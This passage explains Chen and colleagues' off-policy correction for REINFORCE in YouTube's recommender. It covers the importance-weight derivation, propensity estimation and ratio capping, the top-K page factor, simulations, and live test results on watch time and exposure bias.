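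Chen and colleagues simulated ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, where the worst item appeared most often in the records and the best appeared least often. The formula gives the best item a probability of only 4.5%, the same as the worst, and gives the two middle items the highest probabilities.

The formula preserves an old imbalance but doesn't enlarge it. If the simulated system collected new records with each new policy and trained on them fully, each round would multiply the odds between two items by the ratio of their rewards. After ten rounds the best item would reach 46%. The imbalance grows only if something favours the leading items further. Showing only the most probable videos does this, because nobody sees a video just below the cut-off, so it gets no clicks.

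The correction multiplies each update by π(a)/β(a), which gives less weight to videos that the records over-represent. Averaged over the records, β cancels:

Σ β(a) × (π(a)/β(a)) × r(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a)

The right-hand side is the ordinary REINFORCE gradient. In the simulation, the corrected model settled on the best item however skewed the records were.

YouTube didn't know β, because the records mixed the choices of many systems, so Chen and colleagues trained a second output of the network to estimate it. They also capped the ratio at about 20, since one lucky click on a video that is rare in the records could otherwise produce a huge update. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%. The correction covers only the current recommendation and ignores how earlier ones changed what the user saw. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using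 REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends it by multiplying the ratios for several recommendations in a row.

Removing the bias in the data brings back the original problem, because REINFORCE drives the policy towards a single best item. YouTube shows a whole page, so the second-best video matters too. If the system draws K times from the policy, the chance that video a appears is 1 − (1 − π(a))^K. Maximising reward for the page multiplies each update by the derivative of this chance:

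K (1 − π(a))^(K−1)

The factor is close to K for a rare video and close to zero for one that is almost certain to appear, so training stops promoting a video once its place on the page is secure. Chen and colleagues simulated a page of two items chosen from ten, one with a reward of 10, one with a reward of 9 and eight with a reward of 1. The ordinary correction gave nearly all the probability to the best item. With the extra factor, the ideal split between the top two is 53% to 47%, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates the simulated split at about 60% to 40%.

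YouTube tested each change on real users:

| Change | Watch time | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for past choices | no significant change | 0.53% more videos viewed |
| Extra factor for a whole page | +0.85% | 0.16% fewer videos viewed |
| Training on some randomly varied recommendations | +0.07% | none reported |

The correction also nearly tripled the share of selections from outside the earlier model's favourites. The two models used the same reward and the same records, so the experiment is good evidence that past exposure had been narrowing the selection, an effect Chen and colleagues call "rich get richer". The experiment doesn't show how the narrowing built up from one version of the model to the next. It also covers only one of several systems that proposed videos, and a separate model made the final ranking.

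The gains can't be added together, since YouTube introduced the changes one after another and compared each with the system then in use. Random variation came first and produced the smallest gain in the table. It adds records of videos that the model would otherwise have left out, which reweighting old records can't do. Only 5% of users received the varied recommendations in that test.
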